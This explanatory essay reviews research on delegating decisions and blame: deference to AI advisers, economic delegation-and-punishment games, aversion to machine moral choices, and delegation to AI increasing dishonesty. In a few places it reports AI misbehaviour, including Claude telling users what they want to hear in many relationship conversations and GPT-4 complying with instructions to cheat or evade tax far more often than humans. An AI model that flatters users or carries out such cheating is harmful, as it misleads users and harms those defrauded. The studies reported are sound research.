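In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not settle such questions for users. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, for example, it should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons instead of answering yes or no. Kassirer and colleagues' results suggest that many users would prefer an answer, especially if they are torn, but that patient guidance would restore much of the goodwill lost by withholding one.

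Some users press AI models for an answer and get one. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using another Claude model to rate each one. Among other things, they looked for users who handed over their moral judgements to Claude, which could lead them to adopt the AI's values in place of their own. A user who regularly asked Claude whether she was a good person would count as a moderate case, and one who trusted only Claude's ethical guidance as a severe one. Anthropic reports about one severe case in 2,100 conversations and one moderate case in 210. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Claude seldom pushed users towards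 a view unprompted. Users asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the reply without much argument.

Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors too, and whether this harms them depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patients consider their best interests. In the December sample, the researchers detected no one whose value judgements had demonstrably moved away from their own values, but they could easily have missed such people, who may not notice the change or come back to complain about it. They did find users who sent messages Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

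In a separate set of conversations rated with a thumbs up or down, users gave above-average ratings to those with at least moderate potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the advice, or adopted a judgement, in a way that didn't fit their values. People who rate conversations are not typical users, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a company that trained its assistant to earn immediate approval would probably end up with one that chooses for people too readily.

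An adviser might also choose whatever the user already wanted. Anthropic reports that Claude was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, in 9 per cent of conversations about personal guidance and 25 per cent of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic says that a later model, Opus 4.7, halved the rate for relationships compared with Opus 4.6. A sycophantic adviser can make a user feel that someone else shares the decision when no one else has really judged it.

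### Whether an adviser should choose

Relief is a good reason for an adviser to choose, and it may be enough for parents like those in the interviews. Expertise is another, since a doctor has seen how similar patients fared, and people facing a choice for the first time may not know which of their worries matter. In one of Kassirer and colleagues' experiments, participants felt more confident and comfortable about deciding when the adviser had recommended an option. If Chang is right that some options are on a par, recommending one of them is also less worrying, because the patient has no correct answer of her own for the doctor to override.

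A doctor who chooses for a patient will not have to live with the side effects, and she may care about different things. Surgeons are more likely than other doctors to recommend surgery. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, 2016) reports on recorded consultations at American veterans' hospitals and a randomised experiment. When surgeons admitted this bias, patients trusted them more and became more likely to choose surgery. The surgeons who admitted it also recommended surgery more strongly. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) describes people's fear that turning down advice from someone who has disclosed a conflict of interest will look like an accusation. An adviser's honesty about her motives may therefore make her advice harder to refuse.

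People rarely reject an adviser's recommendation. When Kassirer and colleagues asked participants in one experiment what they would do, about 92 per cent of those who had received a recommendation said they would follow it. They kept the right to decide, but the adviser had nearly all the real authority. This matters mainly when the adviser doesn't share their priorities.

Relief also does not show that the adviser chose well. In another experiment by Botti and colleagues, students whose doctors decided to continue Julie's treatment were less distressed than students who made the choice themselves. This was true even of those who would have stopped treatment. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most of the students who chose had stopped treatment and so had to imagine a death. Still, people who feel better after someone else decides may not notice that the decision was wrong for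 them. Kassirer and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that people who rely on recommendations may gradually become worse at deciding.

A patient can at least tell her doctor what she cares about before asking for a recommendation. The official's case is harder because neither she nor her consultant will have to travel further to see a doctor. A consultant who shared all her values could relieve much of her worry and still recommend something that the smaller clinic's 1,200 patients would not have chosen.

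## How handing a choice to another person moves the blame

An official who lets her deputy choose which clinic to close may feel relieved of regret, but delegating protects her from the anger of patients who lose their clinic only if they blame the deputy. If they still blame her, she has given up control of the decision and gained little in return.

Political scientists have long argued that delegating a decision shifts the blame for it. Herring wrote in 1940 that an American president should act like a general who makes his subordinates responsible for particular goals, because he can disgrace or remove them if they fail. In the 1980s, Fiorina suggested that legislators give regulatory agencies broad mandates partly to disguise their own responsibility for the results. In the same decade, Vaubel suggested that governments let the International Monetary Fund absorb the resentment over harsh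 loan conditions. Bartling and Fischbacher took up these arguments and tried to measure how much blame shifts.

### The delegation and punishment game

The game has four players. One is the *dictator*, economists' term for a player who divides money among people who have no say. She can split 20 points evenly, with 5 for everyone, or choose an unfair split that gives 9 each to herself and a second player, the delegate, and 1 each to two receivers. She can also pass the choice to the delegate, who must then pick one of the same two splits. The dictator and the delegate always receive the same number of points, so they have the same financial interest in the unfair split.

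The computer picks one receiver at random, who can then pay one point to take up to seven points from the other players, divided however he likes. After an unfair split, he has only that one point. Receivers had to state in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so the researchers learned how each would treat a delegated decision even if their own dictator never delegated. Each point was worth about $2.40, and 144 students in Zurich played this version once.

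Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split herself. If she delegated the choice to a second player and he chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from her and 3.96 from him. The two players' combined loss was about the same whether the dictator chose (5.02 points) or delegated (5.27), which suggests that delegation redirected receivers' anger without reducing it. Nearly three-quarters of receivers were willing to give up their last point to punish an unfair dictator.

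Dictators seem to have expected this. The share who delegated rose from 17 per cent when nobody could punish to 56 per cent when receivers could, while the share who chose the unfair split themselves fell from 66 to 17 per cent. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. Because 40 per cent of delegates chose the unfair split, a dictator who delegated could expect 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly.

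The delegates did much worse than the delegators. After punishment, an unfair delegate kept about 5.04 points, hardly more than the 4.80 he would have kept by being fair. His delegator kept 7.69 points from the same unfair split.

Seventeen per cent of the dictators delegated even when nobody could punish them, so fear of punishment cannot explain their choice. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that they wanted the larger payment without having to see themselves as greedy, which would mean they delegated to feel less responsible.

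### Dice, suspicion and practice

Three other versions of the game tested the limits of this protection. In one, the dictator could delegate only to a die. In another, she could not choose the unfair split herself, so she had to choose the fair split or delegate. In the third, people played the original game ten times, in new groups each round. The table gives the average number of points that receivers took after an unfair split.

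| Version | From a dictator who chose it | From a dictator who delegated | From the delegate who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Delegation to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | – |
| No direct unfair choice | – | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 |

The die produced the unfair split 40 per cent of the time, the same rate as the human delegates. A dictator who rolled it therefore exposed the receivers to the same risk as one who delegated to a person, but she lost more than twice as many points, though still fewer than a dictator who chose the unfair split herself. Dictators delegated less often to the die (39 per cent) than to a person (56 per cent), but with about 35 dictators in each version, this difference could be due to chance.

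When dictators could not choose the unfair split directly, delegating should have looked more suspicious, because anyone who wanted that split could get it only through a delegate. Most dictators (78 per cent) delegated, and 64 per cent of their delegates chose unfairly. Receivers were more lenient with these delegates than with those in the original game. But they took only slightly more from the dictators who delegated than they had in the original game, and the increase was not statistically significant.

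Receivers did not learn to see through the manoeuvre in the ten-round version, and their punishments showed no trend over time. Dictators delegated more often as the rounds went on, from 53 per cent of the time in the first five to 66 per cent in the last five. They had less to gain from delegating in this version, though, because punishment was somewhat milder and choosing the unfair split openly paid nearly as well.

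### A formula for responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that receivers punish each player according to how far that player raised the probability of the unfair split. Let *α* be the proportion of dictators who choose the unfair split themselves, *δ* the proportion who delegate, and *β* the proportion of delegates who then choose it. Before anyone acts, the probability of an unfair split is *α* + *δβ*. Delegating changes it to *β*, and an unfair choice by the delegate raises it to 1. The delegator's share of the total rise is

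(*β* − *α* − *δβ*) / (1 − *α* − *δβ*),

and the delegate's share is

(1 − *β*) / (1 − *α* − *δβ*).

If delegating lowers the probability of an unfair split, the delegate alone is responsible if one occurs. Chance cannot be responsible, so a dictator who makes an unfair split more likely by rolling a die is fully responsible if the die produces one. If the split is fair, nobody is responsible.

In the original game, 6 of the 36 dictators chose the unfair split themselves and 20 delegated. Eight of those 20 delegates chose it, so the unfair split came about in 14 of 36 groups, or 38.9 per cent. Delegating raised its probability by 1.1 percentage points, from 38.9 to 40 per cent, and the delegate's choice raised it by another 60, to 100 per cent. The delegator's share of the responsibility is therefore 1.1 divided by 61.1, or about 2 per cent. Bartling and Fischbacher also arrive at 2 per cent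 using the guesses of 32 people whom they paid to predict how the players had behaved.

Yet of the 5.27 points receivers took, 1.31, or about 25 per cent, came from the delegator. Some of this gap has little to do with delegating. When a dictator chose the unfair split herself, receivers still took 0.75 points from the second player, who had made no decision. They apparently took some points from anyone who profited. Subtracting 0.75 from the losses of both delegator and delegate reduces the delegator's share to about 15 per cent, still far above the share given by the formula.

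The rest of the gap may arise because the formula compares delegating with what dictators do on average. Quite a few dictators were unfair, so delegating looks almost harmless. Receivers may instead have compared it with the fair split that the dictator could have guaranteed. *Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022) describes a rival measure, proposed by Engl in 2018, that makes this kind of comparison. It is based on how likely a different outcome would have been if the person had acted differently. After a delegate makes an unfair decision, this measure holds both players fully responsible, because either could have prevented the result for certain by choosing the fair split. It therefore predicts that they should share the punishment equally. The actual division lies between the two predictions.

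Comparing people with the average also means, strangely, that an official could escape blame for delegating merely because other officials usually behave worse. If a quarter of the dictators had chosen the unfair split themselves, instead of a sixth, and the other figures had stayed the same, the formula would have cleared every delegator of all blame.

Still, the responsibility formula predicted punishment better than its rivals did. Bartling and Fischbacher compared how much of the variation in punishment each theory explained, using 1,788 observations from all the one-shot games with punishment, including one in which dictators could not delegate. A measure based only on the outcome, under which receivers punish everyone who gains from an unfair split, explained 21 per cent. A measure of intention, or how unkind a player's action was given what would probably follow, explained 29 per cent.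 The product of these two measures explained 37 per cent, and the responsibility formula explained 42 per cent. Combining all the measures added only one percentage point.

The formula is very wrong about delegators, but it still does well overall because it predicts the big contrasts correctly. Receivers punish the person who makes the unfair choice far more than anyone else, and they punish almost nobody when the result is fair. Much of what the formula doesn't explain is disagreement among receivers. Faced with the same unfair dictator, 29 of 71 receivers took all seven points from her and did not punish the second player, while 19 punished neither.

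### Delegates who have no good option

A delegate in Zurich could always have been fair, so receivers had good reason to blame him when he wasn't. The official's deputy has no fair option because the budget pays for only one clinic. Oexl and the economist Zachary Grossman tested a game closer to the deputy's situation. A dictator in California could split $20 evenly among four people or choose one of two unfair splits. Both unfair splits gave $9 each to her and the second player, $2 to one receiver and nothing to the other. If she delegated, the second player could choose only between the two unfair splits. Everyone knew that delegating ruled out a fair result.

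Delegating still reduced the dictator's punishment. Receivers took an average of $2.58 from dictators who chose an unfair split themselves and $1.92 from those who did it through a delegate. The second player lost $0.95 when the dictator made the choice and $1.72 when he made it himself. Bartling and Fischbacher's formula assigns him no responsibility in the second case, because an unfair result was certain before he acted, but he took 47 per cent of the punishment.

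In another version, the delegate could only press a button that made the computer pick one of the unfair splits at random. His loss barely rose, from $1.06 to $1.20. This version had only 32 receivers, compared with 81 in the other, but the contrast suggests that people blame a delegate for making a choice, even if none of his options was fair, and blame him less only when he has nothing to choose.

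The deputy can therefore expect some blame for a closure that the budget made unavoidable, but the official should not count on much protection. Delegating to a powerless intermediary reduced the dictator's punishment by about a quarter. In Zurich, where the delegate was free to be fair, delegating reduced it by more than two-thirds. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in other ways, but a delegate with no decent alternative would probably draw less anger than one who had turned a decent alternative down.

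Some selfish dictators did not protect themselves by delegating. In the version where delegates had a choice, 15 of 40 dictators delegated, 12 were fair and 13 openly chose an unfair split. Those 13 could have expected $7.08 by delegating, compared with $6.25 by choosing openly, with no risk that the delegate would be generous. Oexl suspects that some people feel it is wrong to pass their dirty work to someone else. She found no sign that those who acted openly had underestimated how much delegating would save them, but only ten of them had answered questions about the punishment they expected.

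### Less blame, or only another target

Receivers in both games could take away at most seven points or dollars in total. Taking more from the delegate left less that they could take from the dictator, so this limit may partly explain why the dictator escaped punishment.

*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) describes a game without this problem, because only the first player could lose money. She had the right to split $10 with a receiver who had nothing. She could split it herself or sell that right to an intermediary, who already had $5 and would then split the $10. If she sold the right for $10, the intermediary had to keep the full $10 to cover the price, and the receiver got nothing. A fourth player saw all this and could reduce the first player's earnings by any amount.

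Punishers took an average of $5.22 from players who kept the $10 directly and $4.30 from those who charged an intermediary $10 for the right to split it. The reduction is only about 18 per cent, but punishers could not punish anyone else, so anger diverted to the intermediary cannot explain it. The effect faded when the first player behaved less badly, with average punishments of $2.03 and $2.02 for a profit of $7.

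A punisher might have forgotten the intermediary's $5 and thought that the sale gave another poor player a chance to earn something. To check this, Coffman looked only at cases in which the first player had left a dollar or less to share, and at punishers who showed no sign of blaming the intermediary. They still punished indirect selfishness less than direct selfishness. Coffman concludes that people judge an act more by the fairness of its direct results than by its overall fairness. This was true even when the intermediary was completely passive.

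Some of his other results are less clear. When the first player could let someone else take the money, using a third party made no reliable difference to the punishment ($4.08 without one and $3.67 with one). In a further version with 24 participants, the first player could require the intermediary to take money from the receiver and hand it over. This reduced the punishment for a $10 profit from $7.67 to $6.38. An intermediary therefore seems to reduce anger at the person behind the act, but modestly and not in every setting.

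People might also be lenient because they don't notice that an indirect act is as bad as a direct one. In a study by Paharia and colleagues, cited by Oexl, people who judged invented stories about unethical behaviour were more lenient towards someone who had acted through an intermediary, but only when they read the stories one at a time. The receivers in the punishment games, however, were lenient even though they decided about direct and delegated choices in the same sitting.

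### Agents for hire and chains of decisions

The Zurich dictators could delegate only to the person the computer had assigned them, and more than half of these delegates were fair. Overall, the option to delegate did not harm the receivers. When receivers could punish, 61 per cent of groups ended with the fair split if delegation was possible, compared with 63 per cent if it wasn't.

Recipients fared worse in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), where principals could hire agents to decide how much money to share. Across several versions of the experiment, recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to Bartling and Fischbacher's summary, the principals felt less responsible, while the agents felt they were only carrying out orders. Agents who can be rehired also have a reason to please the principal,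 which the Zurich delegates lacked.

Recipients may also be reluctant to punish someone when doing so would hurt that person's agent. Bartling and Fischbacher describe bargaining experiments by Fershtman and Gneezy in which one side could send a delegate who was paid if the other side accepted his offer. People accepted worse offers from these delegates, perhaps because refusing would have cost the delegate his payment.

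Decisions in organisations often pass through more than two people. The official might ask her deputy for a proposal, which then goes to a committee, and each of them could stop the closure. Anselm and colleagues studied such a chain with groups of five voters and five recipients. The voters chose in turn between a fair and an unfair split of 50 points, knowing how everyone before them had voted, and the majority decided. A recipient could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from each voter. This avoids the problem of the shared limit, because punishing one voter did not reduce how much a recipient could punish the others.

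Recipients punished people who voted for the unfair split, especially if the result was still open when they voted. They were harshest on whoever cast the third and deciding vote. The first person to vote for the unfair split received no extra punishment for being first, even though eye-tracking showed that recipients, if anything, gave that person the most attention. But only some recipients focused their punishment on the deciding voter. Others punished every unfair vote whether or not it made a difference, and some hardly punished at all.

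These results suggest that the official would lose little by starting the process if someone else took the last step that could have prevented the closure. Voters seemed partly aware of this and sometimes left the deciding vote to another person when casting it would bring blame. But the order may matter less when people decide together. Anselm and colleagues cite work by Duch and colleagues on simultaneous votes, in which the power to make the proposal was important in how people assigned responsibility.

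### Delegating the bad news

An official could also make the decision herself and ask someone else to announce it. Companies do this when they hire a consultant to tell employees they have lost their jobs. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott (2018) tested whether this shifts the blame, in an experiment with 868 people in Spain. They used the same 5-5-5-5 and 9-9-1-1 splits, but the dictator always made the decision. Then either she or a spokesperson announced it to the receivers. The spokesperson also got 9 points' worth of money from the unfair split.

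Whoever announced an unfair split had to pick one of two prepared messages, one expressing regret and the other saying that the dictator needed the money and that the receivers would have done the same. Receivers could then pay €1 to take up to €3.50 from the dictator and up to €3.50 from the spokesperson.

Delegating the announcement backfired, because receivers punished both the dictator and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when the spokesperson delivered the news. The reason seems to be that spokespeople chose the message of regret more often than dictators did, and receivers punished more harshly after that message, whoever sent it. When Garofalo and Rott controlled for the choice of message, punishment did not depend on who delivered it.

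They interpret this as a reaction to blame-shifting, since receivers may have read an expression of regret as an attempt to disown the decision. In other versions of the game, receivers had to take the same amount from both people, so neither could shift blame to the other. Neither the messenger nor the message affected punishment in those versions. This supports the interpretation, because a merely irritating message should have increased punishment there too.

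The experiment tested only two messages, and a skilled spokesperson would probably have found a better one. But it suggests that an official who makes a choice herself but sends her deputy to face the patients gains little if the patients know the decision was hers.

### Credit for good decisions

Delegating moves credit as well as blame. Argenton and colleagues replaced the punishments in the Zurich game with rewards, letting receivers award up to seven extra points to the dictator, the delegate or both without losing any of their own. A dictator who chose the fair split herself received 3.24 points on average. When she delegated and the delegate chose the fair split, she received 2.13 and the delegate received 3.16.

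Receivers gave 2.13 points to a delegator whose delegate behaved well, but even that may overstate the credit she got for delegating. When a dictator chose the fair split herself, receivers gave nearly as many points (2.05) to the second player, who had done nothing.

Receivers also used small rewards as a kind of punishment. Dictators who chose the unfair split got 0.53 points, while the second player, who had watched and profited, got 1.67. When a delegate chose that split, the delegator got 1.67 points and the delegate 0.57. This pattern looks much like the one in the punishment game, although Argenton and colleagues note that people in earlier research tended to punish bad behaviour more strongly than they rewarded good behaviour.

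Dice were an exception. A dictator who rolled a die that came up fair received 2.76 points, not significantly fewer than the 3.01 received by one who chose the fair split herself. In Bartling and Fischbacher's version, rolling a die removed about a third of the punishment for an unfair result. The two experiments suggest that a person who leaves a decision to chance can escape some of the blame and keep most of the credit, although they involved different participants and one was online.

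Being able to earn credit did not noticeably change how often people delegated. Sixteen per cent delegated when receivers could give rewards and 10 per cent when they couldn't, a difference well within chance. Credit also shifts in settings other than games about dividing money. Coffman found that people rewarded donors less for providing mosquito nets to pregnant women in Kenya when the description made the charity that bought the nets more prominent.

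### Managers, officials and consultants

The basic result has held up in replications. Argenton and colleagues ran the original punishment game online with American students and found the same pattern as in Zurich. Oexl's results, from a game with a weaker delegate, are consistent with this pattern. It is harder to know how much the pattern applies to people who hold an office.

Dictators in these games got their role by chance and had made no promises, whereas the official accepted a duty to look after the patients of her region. Under the English rules, a health board also remains accountable for functions it delegates, but no one told the receivers in these experiments that a delegator would still have to answer for the result. Such a rule might make people less willing to excuse a delegator, and an experimenter could test this by adding one sentence to the instructions.

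An unfair dictator also takes money from the people who then judge her, whereas the official gains nothing personally from closing either clinic. Hill (2015) objects in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* that dictator games measure blameworthy behaviour only indirectly, through reactions to unequal divisions of wealth. Participants may not regard an unequal division as wrong, in which case the games might not measure blame-shifting. Hill ran an experiment with a more direct measure and still found that people could evade blame by delegating to a powerless intermediary, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how participants feel about unequal splits.

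Games that give players the roles of employer and worker come a little closer to real management. Argenton and colleagues review experiments in which workers choose how much effort to make after learning their wage. Workers made less effort for a low wage, and more for a high one, if the employer had set it than if a neutral third party or a random device had. A manager could therefore benefit from letting someone else decide the size of a necessary pay cut, and from announcing a raise as her own decision.

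The Zurich delegates absorbed most of the punishment, even though they had no special knowledge or standing and the law gave them no separate responsibility. An official can therefore deflect some of the blame without an exceptionally qualified delegate, as long as people can see that the delegate was free to choose. The games are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for an official, because the receivers knew exactly what each player had done, while patients would have to work out who had decided from news reports and rumours.

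Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that deflecting blame can be an important reason for hiring consultants, since their advice often leads directly to unpopular decisions. They offer this as an illustration and did not test it. A consultant who only gives advice differs from the delegates in their game because the manager still makes the decision. In the voting experiment, the person whose choice settled the result was punished most, and a manager who acts on a consultant's report is in that position. A consultant should therefore shield her less than a delegate with real power would, particularly if the consultant's only visible task is to deliver the news.

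Outside advisers are useful scapegoats because the people affected cannot easily punish them. Oexl points out that a sensible principal might choose an agent for this reason, as when a manager hires a consultant to carry out an unpopular decision. Employees can retaliate against a colleague who picked them for redundancy, but a consultant will soon have left. She also thinks that observers might eventually learn to blame the person who delegated. The receivers in Zurich did not learn this in ten rounds, but they met a new group each time, so they could not watch the same person delegate unpleasant decisions repeatedly.

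Oexl notes that an agent who regularly takes punishment for someone else will presumably want to be paid for it. Delegates in these experiments could not refuse the job or negotiate a fee, and those in California underestimated how much of the blame would fall on them. A consulting firm can charge for the damage to its reputation. The deputy will probably receive the same salary whichever clinic he closes, and he will still be working in the region afterwards.

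## Whether an algorithm can take the responsibility

Receivers in Zurich could take money from a human delegate, but an algorithm has no earnings or career to lose. If people need a person to blame, they will probably put most of the blame on an official who lets software choose which clinic to close. Consistent with this, receivers punished dictators more for delegating to a die than for delegating to a person.

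People want to punish someone when they see harm, but harm done by a machine may leave them without a suitable target. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) discusses this problem, which the philosopher John Danaher calls the *retribution gap*. People may still look for a culprit. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some Arizonans attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

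A machine might still help someone who doesn't want to make a choice. The official may feel less responsible once the software has chosen, whether or not her patients agree, and she doesn't have to worry about burdening her deputy. But she would have to be willing to let a machine decide, and most people say they dislike that idea.

### Aversion to machines in moral choices

Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) explain that researchers usually trace this form of algorithm aversion to beliefs about what machines lack. People doubt that machines can feel compassion or guilt, and expect them to overlook the particulars of a case. Myers and Everett also found that people expect AI advisers to be utilitarian.

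The reluctance also shows in behaviour. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) let people delegate a task that affected someone else. *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reports that in an earlier version of the work, 26.5 per cent delegated to a computer and 73.5 per cent to a person, although the computer's algorithm copied human behaviour. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained the pattern. Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people may be averse to using machines in moral matters as such.

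Their participants chose whether a machine or a person would decide. Someone facing a painful decision often chooses instead between passing it to a machine and making it herself, and that role may change what she wants. Hüholt and Szech point to earlier research on self-driving cars, in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but preferred not to ride in one.

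### Giving a real donation decision to AI

Hüholt and Szech tested this in two experiments with 5,639 participants, who decided which of two charities would receive a donation. If they did nothing, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net for one child. They could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A supplements. When the decision was real, the experimenters carried it out for one participant in ten. The decision did not affect the participants' own pay.

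Before choosing, participants could hand over the decision, some to another participant and others to an AI they learned nothing more about. Anyone who delegated would never find out which charity received the money.

In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students at a technical university in Karlsruhe, 6.75 per cent delegated to a person and 17 per cent to the AI. In the second, with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 18.3 and 27.8 per cent. The preference for AI did not differ reliably between the two countries, or by age, gender or ethnicity, so it was not limited to engineering students.

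As in Steffel and Williams's research, people who found the choice harder delegated more often. In the first experiment, 9.8 per cent of those who called the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 23.7 per cent of those who called it very difficult. But making the choice sound unpleasant had no reliable effect. Half the students had to decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy, and 12.6 per cent of them delegated, compared with 11.2 per cent of those who were awarding a donation. Destroying one voucher leaves the other charity with its money, so these students may have noticed that their decision was much the same as awarding a donation.

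Participants might have avoided the human delegate out of politeness. He had no extra work, because the experimenters would apply a choice he made for himself, but the instructions did not make this clear. Hüholt and Szech therefore ran a follow-up with 592 Americans and told some of them, in red type, that the other person had already decided and need not know they had delegated to him. Of these, 11.6 per cent delegated, almost the same as the 11 per cent under the original wording. When the delegate was an AI, 18.6 per cent delegated.

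The second experiment also compared real decisions with hypothetical ones. Real stakes raised delegation to AI from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent. Hüholt and Szech had predicted the rise but not the fall. They suggest that when a human has to make a real decision, people feel they ought to make it themselves, whereas using a machine seems like a different kind of procedure.

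The comparison is flawed because participants in the hypothetical version knew they would not have to pick a charity even if they kept the decision, so delegating saved them no effort. Saving effort could explain part of the rise in delegation to AI, but it should have raised delegation to people as well.

### Believing in the machine

Participants' reasons for delegating to the AI do not fit well with the idea that they wanted to shed responsibility. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and only 19 per cent wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4 per cent gave the first reason and 44 per cent gave the second.

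The percentages come from small groups. About 400 people had the option of delegating to the AI and about 400 to a person, but only 68 and 27 did so. Of these, 13 in the AI group and 12 in the other said they wanted to be rid of the responsibility, but 29 more people in the AI group than in the other said their delegate would choose better.

Hüholt and Szech argue that this belief is partly an excuse. Someone who lets a stranger choose where her donation goes has little reason to think the stranger will choose better, so she can hardly deny that she is avoiding the choice. But few people know how well an AI chooses between charities, so someone who delegates to one can tell herself that it chooses very well and that delegating is sensible. Economists call this *moral wiggle room*, meaning that the situation is unclear enough for people to serve themselves without feeling that they have done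 wrong.

To test the argument, the researchers asked everyone in the second experiment, including those who could delegate only to a person, to rate AI's ability to make such decisions on a five-point scale. Participants who could delegate only to a person gave an average rating of 2.47, whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Those who could delegate to AI gave an average of 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. The groups were random, so their opinions of AI should have been similar at the start. Being able to use the AI apparently improved people's opinion of it, and more so when the decision was real.

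The shift between hypothetical and real decisions is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. Participants also credited AI with slightly more capacity for feelings such as compassion and guilt when the decision was real, but not with more capacity to think and plan.

Participants gave these ratings after they had decided, so some may have delegated first and found the justification later. Those who delegated to the AI gave it about 3.5 on average. Those who could have delegated to it but kept the decision gave it 2.4, the same rating as people who kept the decision when they could have delegated to a person. People who already thought well of AI had more reason to use it, which must explain part of this gap.

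People who think an AI would choose better are also not obviously deceiving themselves. Charity evaluators publish estimates of what it costs to save a life, and a participant might reasonably expect an AI to know them. The belief was wrong in this case because the AI was a neural network trained on the decisions of participants who had chosen for themselves, so it imitated people like them. But Hüholt and Szech had told participants nothing about this.

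### Whether people feel less responsible

Hüholt and Szech also measured responsibility directly, using a five-point rating that combined how responsible participants felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how strongly they felt it was their duty to decide. People who delegated to a person scored 0.76 points lower than people who kept the decision. The gap was 0.24 points wider for people who delegated to an AI, which the researchers take as a sign that AI is especially good at relieving people of responsibility.

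The regression results suggest a less striking reading, because most of the extra gap comes from people who kept the decision. They felt more responsible when the alternative was an AI than when it was a person. People who delegated felt about equally responsible whether they chose an AI (about 3.1) or a person (about 3.2). People who felt less responsible to begin with may also have been more likely to delegate.

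Kirchkamp and Strobel's earlier experiment also found little difference between sharing a decision with a computer and sharing it with a person. In the experiment, 399 participants in Jena played a dictator game. The fair option gave everyone 5 units of money, while the selfish option gave 6 to each person on the deciding side and 1 to the recipient. Some dictators decided alone, and others shared the decision with a second person or a computer. When the decision was shared, the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it.

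In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, dictators who shared the decision with a person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer felt about 16 points less responsible. The difference between these two groups was well within chance, as were the differences in guilt and in the number of selfish choices. *Algorithms as partners in crime*, by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, similarly reports that people made much the same decisions whether a machine or another person could correct them.

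Participants in Jena knew that the computer chose each option as often as earlier human players had, so they could hardly imagine that it had special wisdom. Hüholt and Szech's participants knew nothing about the AI in that study and could assume anything about it, which may be why it appealed to them more than a person did.

Freisinger and Schneider, cited by Hüholt and Szech, studied a hypothetical layoff decision and found through interviews that the main motive for delegating to AI was relief from responsibility. But the people affected by the layoffs preferred a human to decide when the decision-maker was acting on her own behalf.

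### Telling a machine what to do

People who delegate to a machine normally have to tell it what they want, but they can choose how explicit to be. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how this choice affects cheating. Their participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

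Among participants who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75 per cent were honest when they wrote a rule for each number, such as which number to report after rolling a two. When they trained the machine by picking one of three sets of examples, about half picked the honest set. When they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

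This experiment had 597 participants. Another, with 801, made delegation optional, and the people who delegated were honest about as often as before. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when they could leave their instructions vague.

Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she never asked for a lie, because she did not have to write one, such as "if the die shows one, report six". The wording of the dial might also have suggested that profit was a legitimate aim. Changing its labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" did not change the result, but these labels could carry the same suggestion.

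These experiments don't show that machines in themselves encourage cheating, because participants could use a dial to instruct only machines, not humans. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the participants' own account. There was no good evidence that they asked the machine for more cheating than they asked the human for (*p* = 0.12). The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports some evidence of a difference when a second task, on tax evasion, is included. Still, vague instructions seem to matter more than whether a machine receives them, and a manager who tells her staff to hit a target and doesn't ask how they did it has a similar excuse.

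Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 93 per cent, even though the humans could earn a bonus for complying. In the tax task, the rates were 26 and 61 per cent. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and the three others that the researchers tested, so these rates may not hold for current systems. But a deputy who thinks a decision is wrong can refuse to make it and leave the official with the problem she was trying to give away, which a more compliant machine would be less likely to do.

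*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) describes a dictator game in which participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. About 35 per cent did so, although it made the experiment much longer, and they gave away significantly less than the others.

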